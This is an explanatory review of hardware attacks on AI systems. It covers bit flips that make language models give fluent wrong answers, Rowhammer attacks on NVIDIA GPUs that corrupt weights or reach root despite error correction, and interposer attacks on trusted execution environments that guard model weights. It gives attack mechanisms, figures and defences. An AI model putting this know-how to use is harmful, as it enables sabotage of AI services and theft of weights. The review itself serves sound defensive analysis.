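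Other attacks have different goals. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack meant to make mixture-of-experts models generate text endlessly, which would tie up the service. *TFL* (2026) reviews earlier work in which flipping chosen bits weakened models' safety training.

### SilentStriker: wrong answers in readable prose

An owner notices when a model suddenly writes gibberish. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to give wrong answers in fluent language, so that users would mistake the damage for ordinary chatbot errors. They searched for bit flips that made the important words of the correct answer less likely while keeping *perplexity* low. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it is usually low for fluent text. After the attack, Llama 3.1 8B named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the world's tallest mountain instead of Everest.

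They attacked five public models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Each attack flipped 50 bits if the model used 8-bit integers, or 100 bits if it used a 4-bit floating-point format. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a naturalness score out of 100 from OpenAI's GPT-4o, before and after the attack.

| Model | Accuracy, 8-bit (%) | Naturalness, 8-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit (%) | Naturalness, 4-bit |
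|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3 → 12.3 | 78.1 → 60.5 | 58.0 → 4.4 | 78.2 → 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 → 7.6 | 66.0 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 4.2 | 60.9 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.0 → 8.7 | 83.4 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 9.8 | 81.9 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2 → 0.0 | 91.2 → 60.8 | 77.8 → 0.0 | 90.9 → 57.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7 → 9.1 | 83.8 → 61.2 | 93.3 → 9.8 | 81.5 → 62.8 |

No attacked model scored above 12.6 on two other tests, of reading comprehension and general knowledge. For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran an earlier attack, GenBFA, with the same number of flips, and it cut both accuracy and naturalness to zero. The perplexity of the 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B rose from 19.5 to about 550,000 under GenBFA, but only to 60.4 under SilentStriker.

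The attack needed both parts of its search. The same model's naturalness score fell to 8.5 without the part that protects fluency, and the model still got 63.1 per cent of the maths problems right without the part that suppresses correct answers. For the 4-bit format, the search had to choose bits differently, because the format's 16 patterns stand for unevenly spaced values. Flipping the top bit of a zero produces "minus zero", which changes nothing. Even 500 top-bit flips had no noticeable effect, but 40 flips were enough when the search picked the bit that changed each weight the most.

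The accuracy results are convincing, but the evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade very leniently, allowing 60 to 80 points for text that might be meaningless as long as some words or phrases made sense. Most of the attacked models scored in the low 60s or below. When they asked one about the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for "a simple answer of around 3 numbers", and most users would notice that something was wrong.

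### What an attacker needs in practice

Guo, Rakin, Xu and their colleagues all assumed an attacker who knows every weight and can flip any chosen bit, and they simulated the flips in software. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* also used simulated flips.

It is realistic to assume an attacker knows the weights when a company runs a public model unchanged, but much less so when the model is private. Further training can also make an attacker's list of bits to flip out of date. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that further training changed up to 40 per cent of the 8-bit weights in their image networks.

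Controlling exactly which bits flip is harder. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, and that their positions differ even between chips of the same model. Hammering also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose, which can spoil a planned attack.

Abumandour and colleagues calculated how likely an attacker is to find a suitable memory cell for every bit they want to flip. If the attacker searches one gigabyte of memory and only 0.01 bits per million can flip, the chance is about 1 in 400 for one particular bit and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ for 28 particular bits. Their test server was far more vulnerable, with 37 flippable bits per million. At that rate, the same formula makes one particular bit almost certain, but the chance for 28 is still less than one in a hundred trillion. Results that need only one flip are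 therefore much closer to a practical attack than results that need dozens.

Several studies have used real hardware. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes an attack on image networks in a computer's main memory. The attack searched only among bits that could be flipped in that memory. GPUHammer was a later, similar attack in a GPU's memory. Roy and colleagues measured which bits would flip in three DDR4 chips. They then used those flips, including the unwanted ones, to build a backdoor, which is a hidden fault triggered by a special input. The backdoor worked close to 90 per cent of the time, but only on small image networks whose weights they knew.

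Abumandour and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need to flip specific bits. Quantised models usually keep a small share of their parameters, such as the numbers that control rescaling between layers, in a more precise format. In ResNet-18, one random flip among these parameters typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in an ordinary 8-bit weight typically did not change it. An attacker can therefore use almost any flip that lands in this small group.

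The experiment used a real Intel server whose DDR4 memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. The attacker had no administrator rights and did not know the weights, but could run a program on the same machine and had worked out the model's architecture. The attack brought the median accuracy of six image networks and four language models to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. After preparation, each attack took about half a minute. The models were in main memory, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work on a GPU.

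### When hardware goes wrong by itself

Hardware also produces wrong values without an attacker. *Silent data corruption* happens when a chip gives a wrong result and reports no error, often because of a manufacturing defect or wear. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays, but doesn't give a time period for either figure. At the higher rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, about the size Meta used to train Llama 3, would have around 16 faults.

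According to figures cited in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), silent corruption caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. Both figures cover only the cases that engineers noticed.

Some of these errors are easy to notice, such as a NaN, which can spread from one GPU through the whole cluster and stop training. A wrong value of normal size is harder to find, and Meta warns that the effects can take weeks or months to appear. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports tests on faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Wrong values were rare on average, but some were off by large factors.

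Accidental errors don't look much like the bit flips attackers choose. Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. About half of the wrong values were zero, and only 1 per cent were NaN or infinity. Among the rest, fewer than 40 per cent had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits were the least affected. Tests that flip one random bit are therefore a poor guide to defects in a GPU's circuits, though they may suit memory errors better.

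### Range checks, redundancy and checksums

A range check rejects or limits implausibly large values. It adds little overhead and would catch a weight of 32,768 in a layer whose weights normally lie between −1 and 1. Guo and colleagues evaded such checks by choosing only flips that kept each weight within its layer's normal range. Limiting the values that pass between layers didn't help against Abumandour and colleagues' attack either, because 8-bit image networks already limit those values in nearly the same way. Checking only for NaN and infinity would miss about 99 per cent of the corrupted values that Tung and colleagues simulated.

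Redundancy means repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Running everything twice doubles the computation. Running it three times triples the computation, but allows the majority result to be used when one run is wrong. Huang and colleagues' method needs less computation because it recomputes only the first token of each answer. In their tests, this delayed the first token by 3.4 per cent and caught 82 per cent of the harmful calculation errors. It wouldn't reliably catch a corrupted weight, because both runs would use the same wrong number. To catch that, the second run needs its own copy of the weights, preferably on another machine.

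During training, it can be enough to repeat a step only when something looks wrong. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But errors can be hard to notice. The checks in *TrainSDC* (2026) detected about 80 per cent of errors that affected 100,000 values, but only about 40 per cent of those that affected ten. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

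A *checksum* is a short summary of a set of numbers that changes if one of them does. The simplest is a sum. The weights 3, 7 and 2 add up to 12, but if a flip turns the 3 into −125, they add up to −116. Software can also check a matrix multiplication this way. Suppose a neuron has weights 5 and 6 and receives two inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 6), and applying the weights to that also gives 56. If the two totals differ, the GPU has made a mistake.

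Huang and colleagues used this method on only the most fragile layers, which account for about 31 per cent of the multiplication work, and prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss from the errors they injected. The method misses a weight that was already wrong before the calculation began, because both totals use it and still agree. To catch that, the owner must calculate a checksum from a clean copy of the weights and later compare it with a checksum of the weights in memory.

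Periodic scans for tampering seem practical even for models with billions of weights, although Xu and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive. A GPU serving one user already reads the weights for every token, so checking them once every thousand tokens would add about 0.1 per cent to the memory traffic, plus the time to calculate the checksum. The check must cover every parameter, including the higher-precision ones that Abumandour and colleagues attacked and that many published defences leave unprotected. It must also run often, because a corrupted model keeps answering users until a check finds the error and the owner reloads a clean copy.

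## Can a stranger flip bits in a GPU's memory?

Most experiments on damaged language models flip bits in software, on the researchers' own copy. An attacker who wants to damage a model on somebody else's GPU has to change memory that the system won't let them write to. Rowhammer can do this with an ordinary program that only reads its own data repeatedly. Researchers had studied it mainly in the memory of CPUs and phones until 2025, when a University of Toronto group became the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card, with an attack called GPUHammer. By August 2026, the same group had used Rowhammer to take over an entire computer while the GPU's error correction was on.

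### How reading one row damages the next

Each time a memory chip opens a row of cells, the capacitors in the neighboring rows leak charge a little faster. One opening does no harm, so to flip a bit, a Rowhammer attacker has to open the same rows enough times before the next refresh.

The number of openings this takes has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. Lin and colleagues cite minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of main memory, 10,000 for DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. On their own GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300. With about 22 milliseconds between refreshes and 45 nanoseconds between openings, the card leaves time for

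22,000,000 ns ÷ 45 ns ≈ 489,000 openings

or about 40 times as many as the attacker needs.

Memory makers therefore build in a defence called *target row refresh*. The chip keeps a list of rows that have opened often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's list could hold only 16 rows per bank. An attacker who also opens enough decoy rows can fill the list and keep the rows next to the target off it. But the decoys leave fewer openings for each row. With 24 rows taking turns, each opened about 16,000 times between refreshes, which isn't far above 12,300, so only the weakest cells flipped.

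### Why GPUs looked like hard targets

Attackers had already beaten this defence on ordinary computers by 2020, but GPUs presented further obstacles. An attacker has to know which addresses share a bank and which rows lie close together, but NVIDIA keeps that layout secret, and even an administrator can't look up where in the chips a piece of data is stored. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout from timing, because switching between two rows of the same bank takes longer than reading from different banks.

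GPU memory is also slow to respond. A program that hammers with a single thread, as attacks on CPUs do, manages only about 100,000 openings between refreshes, partly because the refresh period is 22 milliseconds, about a third of DDR4's. If it spreads them over 17 rows, the fewest that overfill the list, each row opens fewer than 6,000 times, less than half the number needed to flip the weakest cell. But GPUs make up for slow memory by running thousands of threads at once, and an attacker can do the same. By hammering with many threads, Lin and colleagues came close to the theoretical maximum rate.

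### Eight flips and five ruined networks

GPUHammer produced eight bit flips in the four banks that Lin and colleagues tested. The card has 384 banks, so they tested about 1 per cent of its memory.

They then attacked five well-known image networks with 16-bit weights, on a GPU that the attacker and victim took turns using. They tried four of the eight flips, each 50 times per network, shifting the victim's data each time so that the flip landed on a different weight. Two of the four always hit the top exponent bit, which makes a typical weight 65,536 times larger. The table shows the worst result for one of those two.

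| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after one flip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 0.10 |
| VGG-16 | 72.2 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 0.08 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2 | 0.08 |
| Inception v3 | 69.9 | 0.04 |

The headline fall in accuracy, from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, comes from ResNet-50, the most accurate of the five models. A score of 0.1 per cent is no better than guessing. The reported figures are the worst of 50 attempts, but eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of the accuracy on average. The other two flips hit the fraction part of a weight and reduced accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

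Error correction was off, which made the attack easier. The victim also used a popular memory manager that gives freed memory straight to the next program, so the attacker could place the weights on a weak memory cell. The damage to 32-bit weights was limited because none of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit.

### From a spoiled model to a hijacked computer

An owner can repair a corrupted model by reloading it. In spring 2026, three teams showed that the same kind of flip could do far more damage if it hit the GPU's *page tables*. These tables translate each program's private addresses into real locations in memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data. The GPU stores the tables in the same chips as everything else, so a flipped bit can redirect an entry to a location the program was never supposed to reach. If that location holds another of the attacker's page tables, the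 attacker can rewrite the translations and then read or change anything in GPU memory.

A model's own weak points matter much less to an attacker who can take control of the page tables. Abumandour and colleagues calculated that an attacker has almost no chance of finding a weak memory cell for each of 28 chosen bits. But a single flip in a suitable place can give the attacker control of the page tables, and with it the ability to overwrite any weight directly or copy all of them.

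Page-table entries also record whether a location is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory, so an attacker who can edit them can use the GPU to reach main memory, including the kernel's memory. A component called the IOMMU can prevent this by restricting which parts of main memory each device may use. However, Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the BIOS disables the IOMMU by default.

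In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues also tested how common the weakness is. They found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, but on none of eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, a 17-fold difference within the same model. On one card, their method averaged about 95 flips per bank, though the abstract gives a higher average of 129, while GPUHammer's method averaged fewer than three. They needed many flips because only 9.2 per cent were in a usable position. After they found a suitable flip, their program took 63 seconds on average to gain access to all of main memory.

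*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacked the page directory, which tells the GPU where to find the page tables. It extended the threat to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an A6000. The researchers also gained *root* access, which is full administrator control of a Linux computer.

The third attack, *GPUBreach*, came from the Toronto group and worked even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU use some main memory to exchange messages with its driver, and the driver didn't check those messages properly. The researchers tampered with the messages so that the driver corrupted the kernel. They also stole secret keys from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption, and weights from a language model. In another test, they changed a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication code, which cut models' accuracy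 from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were still correct, so a checksum of the weights would not have revealed the problem.

| Attack | Cards with flips | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Damage to another user's model | Not involved |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | All GPU and main memory | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | All GPU and main memory; root | Off |
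| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | All GPU memory; root | On |

Error correction would have stopped all four, according to Lin and colleagues, who went on to break it.

### Why error correction fails at three flips

The simplest code with the same strength as a GPU's error correction stores each bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. Any other pattern means at least one bit has flipped, and the memory controller picks the nearest valid pattern.

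| Flips in 0000 | Pattern read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Nearest to 0000, so corrected |
| 2 | 0011 | Equally far from both, so reported as an error |
| 3 | 0111 | Nearest to 1111, so "corrected" to the wrong value |

The *distance* of a code is the smallest number of bits by which two valid patterns differ, which here is four. To correct up to c flips and still detect up to d, where d is at least c, a code needs a distance of at least c + d + 1. Correcting one flip and detecting two therefore takes a distance of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Engineers call this SECDED, for "single error correct, double error detect". Three flips give a worse result than having no correction, because the controller flips a fourth bit and records a successful repair.

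Real codes use far less space than four copies. NVIDIA hasn't published its own, but Lin and colleagues infer from their experiments that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits, an overhead of 6.25 per cent. If a code detects every pair of flips, eight check bits can identify at most 128 different single-bit errors, but 16 bytes of data plus the check byte make 136 bits. So either some pairs go undetected or the layout is a little different.

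The danger depends on how many flips land in the same 16 bytes. If n flips fall at random among N such blocks, the expected number of pairs is roughly

n² ÷ 2N

A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks. The 95 flips per bank in GDDRHammer would produce about one pair in every 1,900 banks, which explains why error correction had seemed sufficient. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes 150 times as many flips produces more than 20,000 times as many pairs.

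### GPUThor

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published an attack of that strength. Earlier attacks had opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. Requesting the adjacent rows more often has little effect, because GPUs merge many repeated requests for the same data. Lin and colleagues avoided this merging and opened the adjacent rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

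The tests covered four banks on each of four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, with error correction off. The last two columns show how often two or three flips fell within the same 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

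The formula predicts about 12 pairs per bank on the A6000, and they found 13 on average. This suggests that most of the pairs are coincidences and that further improvements in hammering would produce many more.

GPUThor's headline figures, up to 500 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer, compare the A5000 with older results from an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increases are about 150-fold and 7,000-fold. The increase over GPUHammer cuts the time needed to find a usable flip on the A6000 and become root from nearly 22 hours to about a minute.

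Lin and colleagues could test error correction only on the A6000, which they owned, because the provider of the three rented cards gave customers no way to turn it on. Over four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to a wrong value. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack as reaching root on all four cards with error correction enabled, but Lin and colleagues show this only for the A6000.

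Detected errors are harmful too, because on these cards each one stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it. Lin and colleagues triggered about one an hour and estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, as an earlier study of cloud machines found, hourly crashes would make a server unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

They also gained root access in two ways. The triple flip made it fairly easy, because the card recorded a repair and the program kept running. This worked even with the IOMMU on. The card detected the double flips but took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program. The corrupted page table remained usable during that time, and the takeover needed less than a millisecond. The double-flip attack required the IOMMU to be off, and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for it.

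Error correction did slow the attack a lot. Finding suitable flips without crashing the card took about four days, although the final step took less than two minutes. The triple flip happened only once, on one card, so it's hard to say how long another attacker would wait for one.

### How NVIDIA and the cloud companies responded

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025. That July, NVIDIA advised customers to enable system-level error correction and said the risk depended on the memory device, platform, design and settings, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. NVIDIA gave Hu and colleagues the same advice about GDDRHammer. After the Toronto group reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. Google paid the group a bug bounty of 600 US dollars for the attack, which ends in full control of a computer.

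The group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services in April 2026. NVIDIA published new guidance in August. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but now together with IOMMU isolation, monitoring of memory errors, and restrictions on untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, forwarded the guidance to its security contacts and noted that the attack had no CVE number, the standard label for a known security flaw. Companies that track flaws by those numbers could easily miss it.

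GPUBreach found two cloud providers that, against NVIDIA's advice, rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. Providers have a commercial reason to leave it off. In tests on an A6000, error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, and it takes up about 6 per cent of the memory.

### Is HBM any safer?

All the cards in these attacks use GDDR6 memory. The largest AI services mostly run on accelerators with HBM, and there is much less evidence that the attacks work on HBM. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e. GPUThor caused none on an A30, which the paper lists under HBM2. It also caused none on the cards Lin and colleagues tested that use GDDR6X, a faster relative of GDDR6.

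Results like these can't establish that HBM is immune. Attack patterns have to suit the defence inside each kind of memory, and the A6000 seemed almost immune until researchers found better patterns. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of each additional card with patterns they had developed for GDDR6. Some of those cards, such as the A10, showed no flips even though they belong to the same family of GPU chips as the four vulnerable ones, so the processor design alone doesn't determine the outcome. HBM2e can also correct single flips inside the memory chip, before the data reaches the rest of the GPU, so an attacker who sees no flips may still have caused some.

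Laboratory tests show that HBM has the underlying weakness. Lin and colleagues cite work that used special test equipment to flip bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 row openings. Yüksel and colleagues tested four HBM2 chips for a related effect, in which the disturbance travels along the columns of the grid instead of between neighbouring rows. It caused 1.6 times as many flips as ordinary leakage after one second, and 2.4 times as many after four. But a working GPU refreshes its memory at least 30 times a second, so these experiments are far from a working attack.

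The evidence is even weaker for newer memory. HBM3 and GDDR7 have error correction inside the chips. Lin and colleagues leave attacks on them to future work, but expect that several simultaneous bit flips could defeat this correction, as has already happened with DDR5 main memory. *GPUBreach* reports that NVIDIA's 2025 notice listed its Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that Rowhammer may affect. These sources give an operator of H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, no reason to expect an imminent attack, but they don't justify calling the GPUs immune in a threat model.

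### Who can run code on the GPU?

In all of these attacks, the attacker starts by running their own program on the GPU, which doesn't require administrator rights or physical access. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot would first have to break into the service.

Other systems routinely give strangers this access. On a university cluster, students submit their own GPU programs. Some cloud platforms, including Google's Kubernetes service, can divide a GPU's time among *containers*, which are packaged programs that share one operating system kernel. Anyone who installs an untrusted GPU program on a workstation grants the same access. The attacks also require less skill than before, because the researchers have released code for several of them.

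The risk depends heavily on how customers share the GPU. NVIDIA's partitioning technology, MIG, gives each customer separate memory channels, so an attacker can't hammer rows next to a neighbour's data. Confidential computing has the same effect because it assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Both should stop an attack like GPUHammer, which damages another customer's model directly. It is less clear whether they would stop attackers from corrupting their own page tables, and *GPUBreach* lists both defences as "unknown". That attack also relies on a feature that lets the CPU and GPU share memory addresses, and some virtual-GPU services disable that feature.

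### Which defences are worth having?

Error correction is worth turning on despite GPUThor. It repairs single flips, which were all GPUHammer needed to ruin a model, and it lengthened the time needed to take over the A6000 from one minute to several days. But an operator who rents GPUs to strangers shouldn't rely on it alone. Turning on the IOMMU as well blocks the version of GPUThor that uses detected errors, so the attacker has to wait for a triple flip, which is much rarer.

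Error correction also makes monitoring possible, because the card counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in that count can reveal an attack, and the attack takes four days to prepare, which gives an administrator time to notice. Lin and colleagues point out that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising, so an alarm has to react to the first burst. They also note that the separate record of damaged rows includes only detected errors, not silent ones. Attackers can read the count of corrected errors too, which helps them find weak cells.

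Operators may also mistake an attack for an ordinary hardware fault. After the ninth uncorrectable error in one bank, the A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty. Lin and colleagues reached that point within 18 hours and warn that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free cards. It would be worse if a cloud company replaced the card and kept the attacker as a customer.

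Giving each customer a separate GPU protects against direct damage to a neighbour's data, but leaves expensive hardware idle when jobs are small. It doesn't stop attacks on the host, since GPUBreach and GPUThor both work with a single user. If eight customers each have their own GPU but run containers on the same server, any customer who becomes root on the server can reach the other seven. A separate virtual machine for each customer is a stronger barrier, because a customer who becomes root inside their own virtual machine usually gains nothing new.

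NVIDIA could also change its software to make existing cards harder to exploit. *GPUBreach* suggests that the driver keep page tables away from users' data and check every message from the GPU before acting on it. Checking the messages would close the route the attack used to get past the IOMMU. Neither change would stop bits from flipping in memory. That requires better hardware defences, such as counting how often each row is opened, which can only come with new cards.

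## Can a trusted execution environment keep out the machine's owner?

Most defences against Rowhammer depend on an honest operator to turn on error correction and keep customers apart. Customers who don't want to trust the operator can use trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are processor features meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of a TEE. Nothing outside the TEE can read its memory, not even the operating system's kernel. Debugging tools, which normally let an administrator pause a program and look inside, don't work on it. The hardware can also sign an attestation of the software running in the TEE. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

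The model's owner, the user and the company providing the computer may not trust each other, as in NVIDIA's trust model. The processor needs both the weights and the prompt in readable form to multiply them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for AI models. A TEE keeps the readable copies in one protected place, so a developer could run its model in a rented data centre or on a customer's own servers without handing over the weights. Users could also keep their prompts from the cloud company.

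Protecting the weights matters most for models with dangerous capabilities. The research institute RAND defines five security levels for weights, and the top two cover theft by state-sponsored groups and the most capable nations. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends TEEs for those two levels but requires that the TEEs protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD treat interposer attacks as out of scope, so their current server processors seem unlikely to meet that requirement.

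### How a confidential session works

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. Everyone involved can inspect its source code. Ideally, each party also builds the program from that code and checks that the results are identical, so nobody can slip in a line that copies the weights. With the most protective options, a session goes roughly like this:

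1. The machine measures the software as it starts. It calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. Suppose the approved software's fingerprint begins with 7f3a. If the operator adds a line that saves prompts to disk, the fingerprint might begin with c219 instead.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the loader has the private key that decrypts it. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
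3. The loader sends the attestation to a *key management service*, which holds the key to the weights. If the signature and fingerprint are correct, the service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back. The operator's software carries the message but can't open it.
4. The loader fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them inside the TEE.
5. The user's device checks an attestation too, then encrypts the prompt so that only the loader can read it.
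6. The CPU encrypts the weights and the prompt again and sends them to the GPU, which has a TEE of its own. The GPU decrypts them in its private memory, and the answer returns by the same route.

NVIDIA's H100 supports the encrypted link in the last step. With a GPU that doesn't, the data crosses the PCIe connection unencrypted, and an operator could record it, as in the Hermes attack. The design also assumes a single GPU, so it doesn't cover the connections between GPUs that share a large model.

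A thief may be able to get the weights without attacking the TEE. If the key management service belongs to the cloud company, someone with a stolen administrator account can change its rules and have it decrypt the weights. RAND's top two levels therefore require the key to stay inside the TEE. The model's owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the loader. Otherwise an attacker can start an old version with a known flaw, wait for it to receive the key as an approved loader, and then exploit the flaw.

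The design depends on the signature in the second step. The key management service can't inspect the machine, so it sends the key to any computer with a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks and theft of the signing key among the risks that a system inherits from its components. They also say that the service provider must guarantee that the signing key hasn't leaked, even though the design treats the provider as untrusted.

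### Why encrypted memory can still leak

The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules, so anyone who taps the wires sees only scrambled data, or *ciphertext*. On current servers this encryption is *deterministic*, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes one secret bit to the same place. The table compares this with encryption that changes every time:

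| Secret bit | Deterministic ciphertext | Changing ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 1 | e07b | 52d8 |
| 1 | e07b | b3f6 |
| 0 | 9c41 | 0e97 |

Someone who sees the deterministic column knows that the secret is either 0110 or 1001, and can tell which after learning any one bit of it. They learn nothing about the secret from the changing column.

Repeated ciphertexts reveal little when the data is unpredictable. AMD's processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold 2¹²⁸ different values, far too many for an attacker to list their ciphertexts. Blocks with only a few possible values are vulnerable. Cryptographic software often creates such blocks because it processes a secret key in small pieces and looks up a precomputed result for each piece. If the pieces are four bits long, an attacker has only 16 results to recognise and can recover a 256-bit key from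 64 lookups.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, cite two earlier attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that used visible ciphertexts to learn a neural network's weights and its users' inputs. AMD now offers *ciphertext hiding*, which prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't prevent a person with an interposer from reading the same ciphertext off the wires.

Encryption also doesn't let the processor detect tampering with the memory. *Integrity* protection adds a check value to each block, calculated with a secret key, so that altered data fails the check. But an attacker could still restore an old block together with its old check value. If a program had changed a setting from "access allowed" to "access denied", for example, the attacker could make the processor read "access allowed" again. *Freshness* protection prevents this by also tracking each block's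 version. If the encryption uses the version number too, the same value looks different after every write, which also removes the repeated patterns.

The version numbers need protection too, or the attacker could restore an old number along with the old block. The usual solution is a tree of checks, in which each level protects the one below and the top stays inside the processor. This adds a lot of overhead for large memories. If every 64 bytes of data had an eight-byte version number, the numbers for one terabyte would take up 125 gigabytes. With eight branches at each point, a tree for 512 megabytes needs about eight levels, and a tree for a terabyte needs about twelve. The processor may have to check several levels each time it reads from memory.

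TEE.fail, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that when Intel moved SGX from personal computers to servers, it switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The move also removed SGX's earlier protection against replaying old data.

### Four attacks with an interposer

Between 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that place a cheap circuit board between the processor and its memory.

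| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the board does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Decodes data with few possible values on Intel servers |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects memory addresses | Corrupts or replays protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Steals attestation keys from Intel servers and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
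| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Reads protected memory and forges attestations on Intel TDX |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) credits WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham. WireTap is passive and uses repeated ciphertexts to build a dictionary of what they stand for. Battering RAM interferes with the memory. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Battering RAM's creators as saying that they can turn the board malicious "with just a flip of a switch", after which it redirects requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

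TEE.fail uses the same listening method on DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and an outdated signal recorder. Their equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they also needed control of the operating system to make the right data pass through that channel. They needed only a single signing operation to recover the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations, and Intel's system rated that machine as fully up to date.

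Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, on an AMD server with ciphertext hiding. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which protects against timing attacks but doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that makes a memory module reject a write and hides the error from the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the attacker doesn't need to read the ciphertext. The quoted price of $159 assumes a batch of ten and excludes labour and development. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the board runs at the memory's full speed, so a drop in speed doesn't reveal it.

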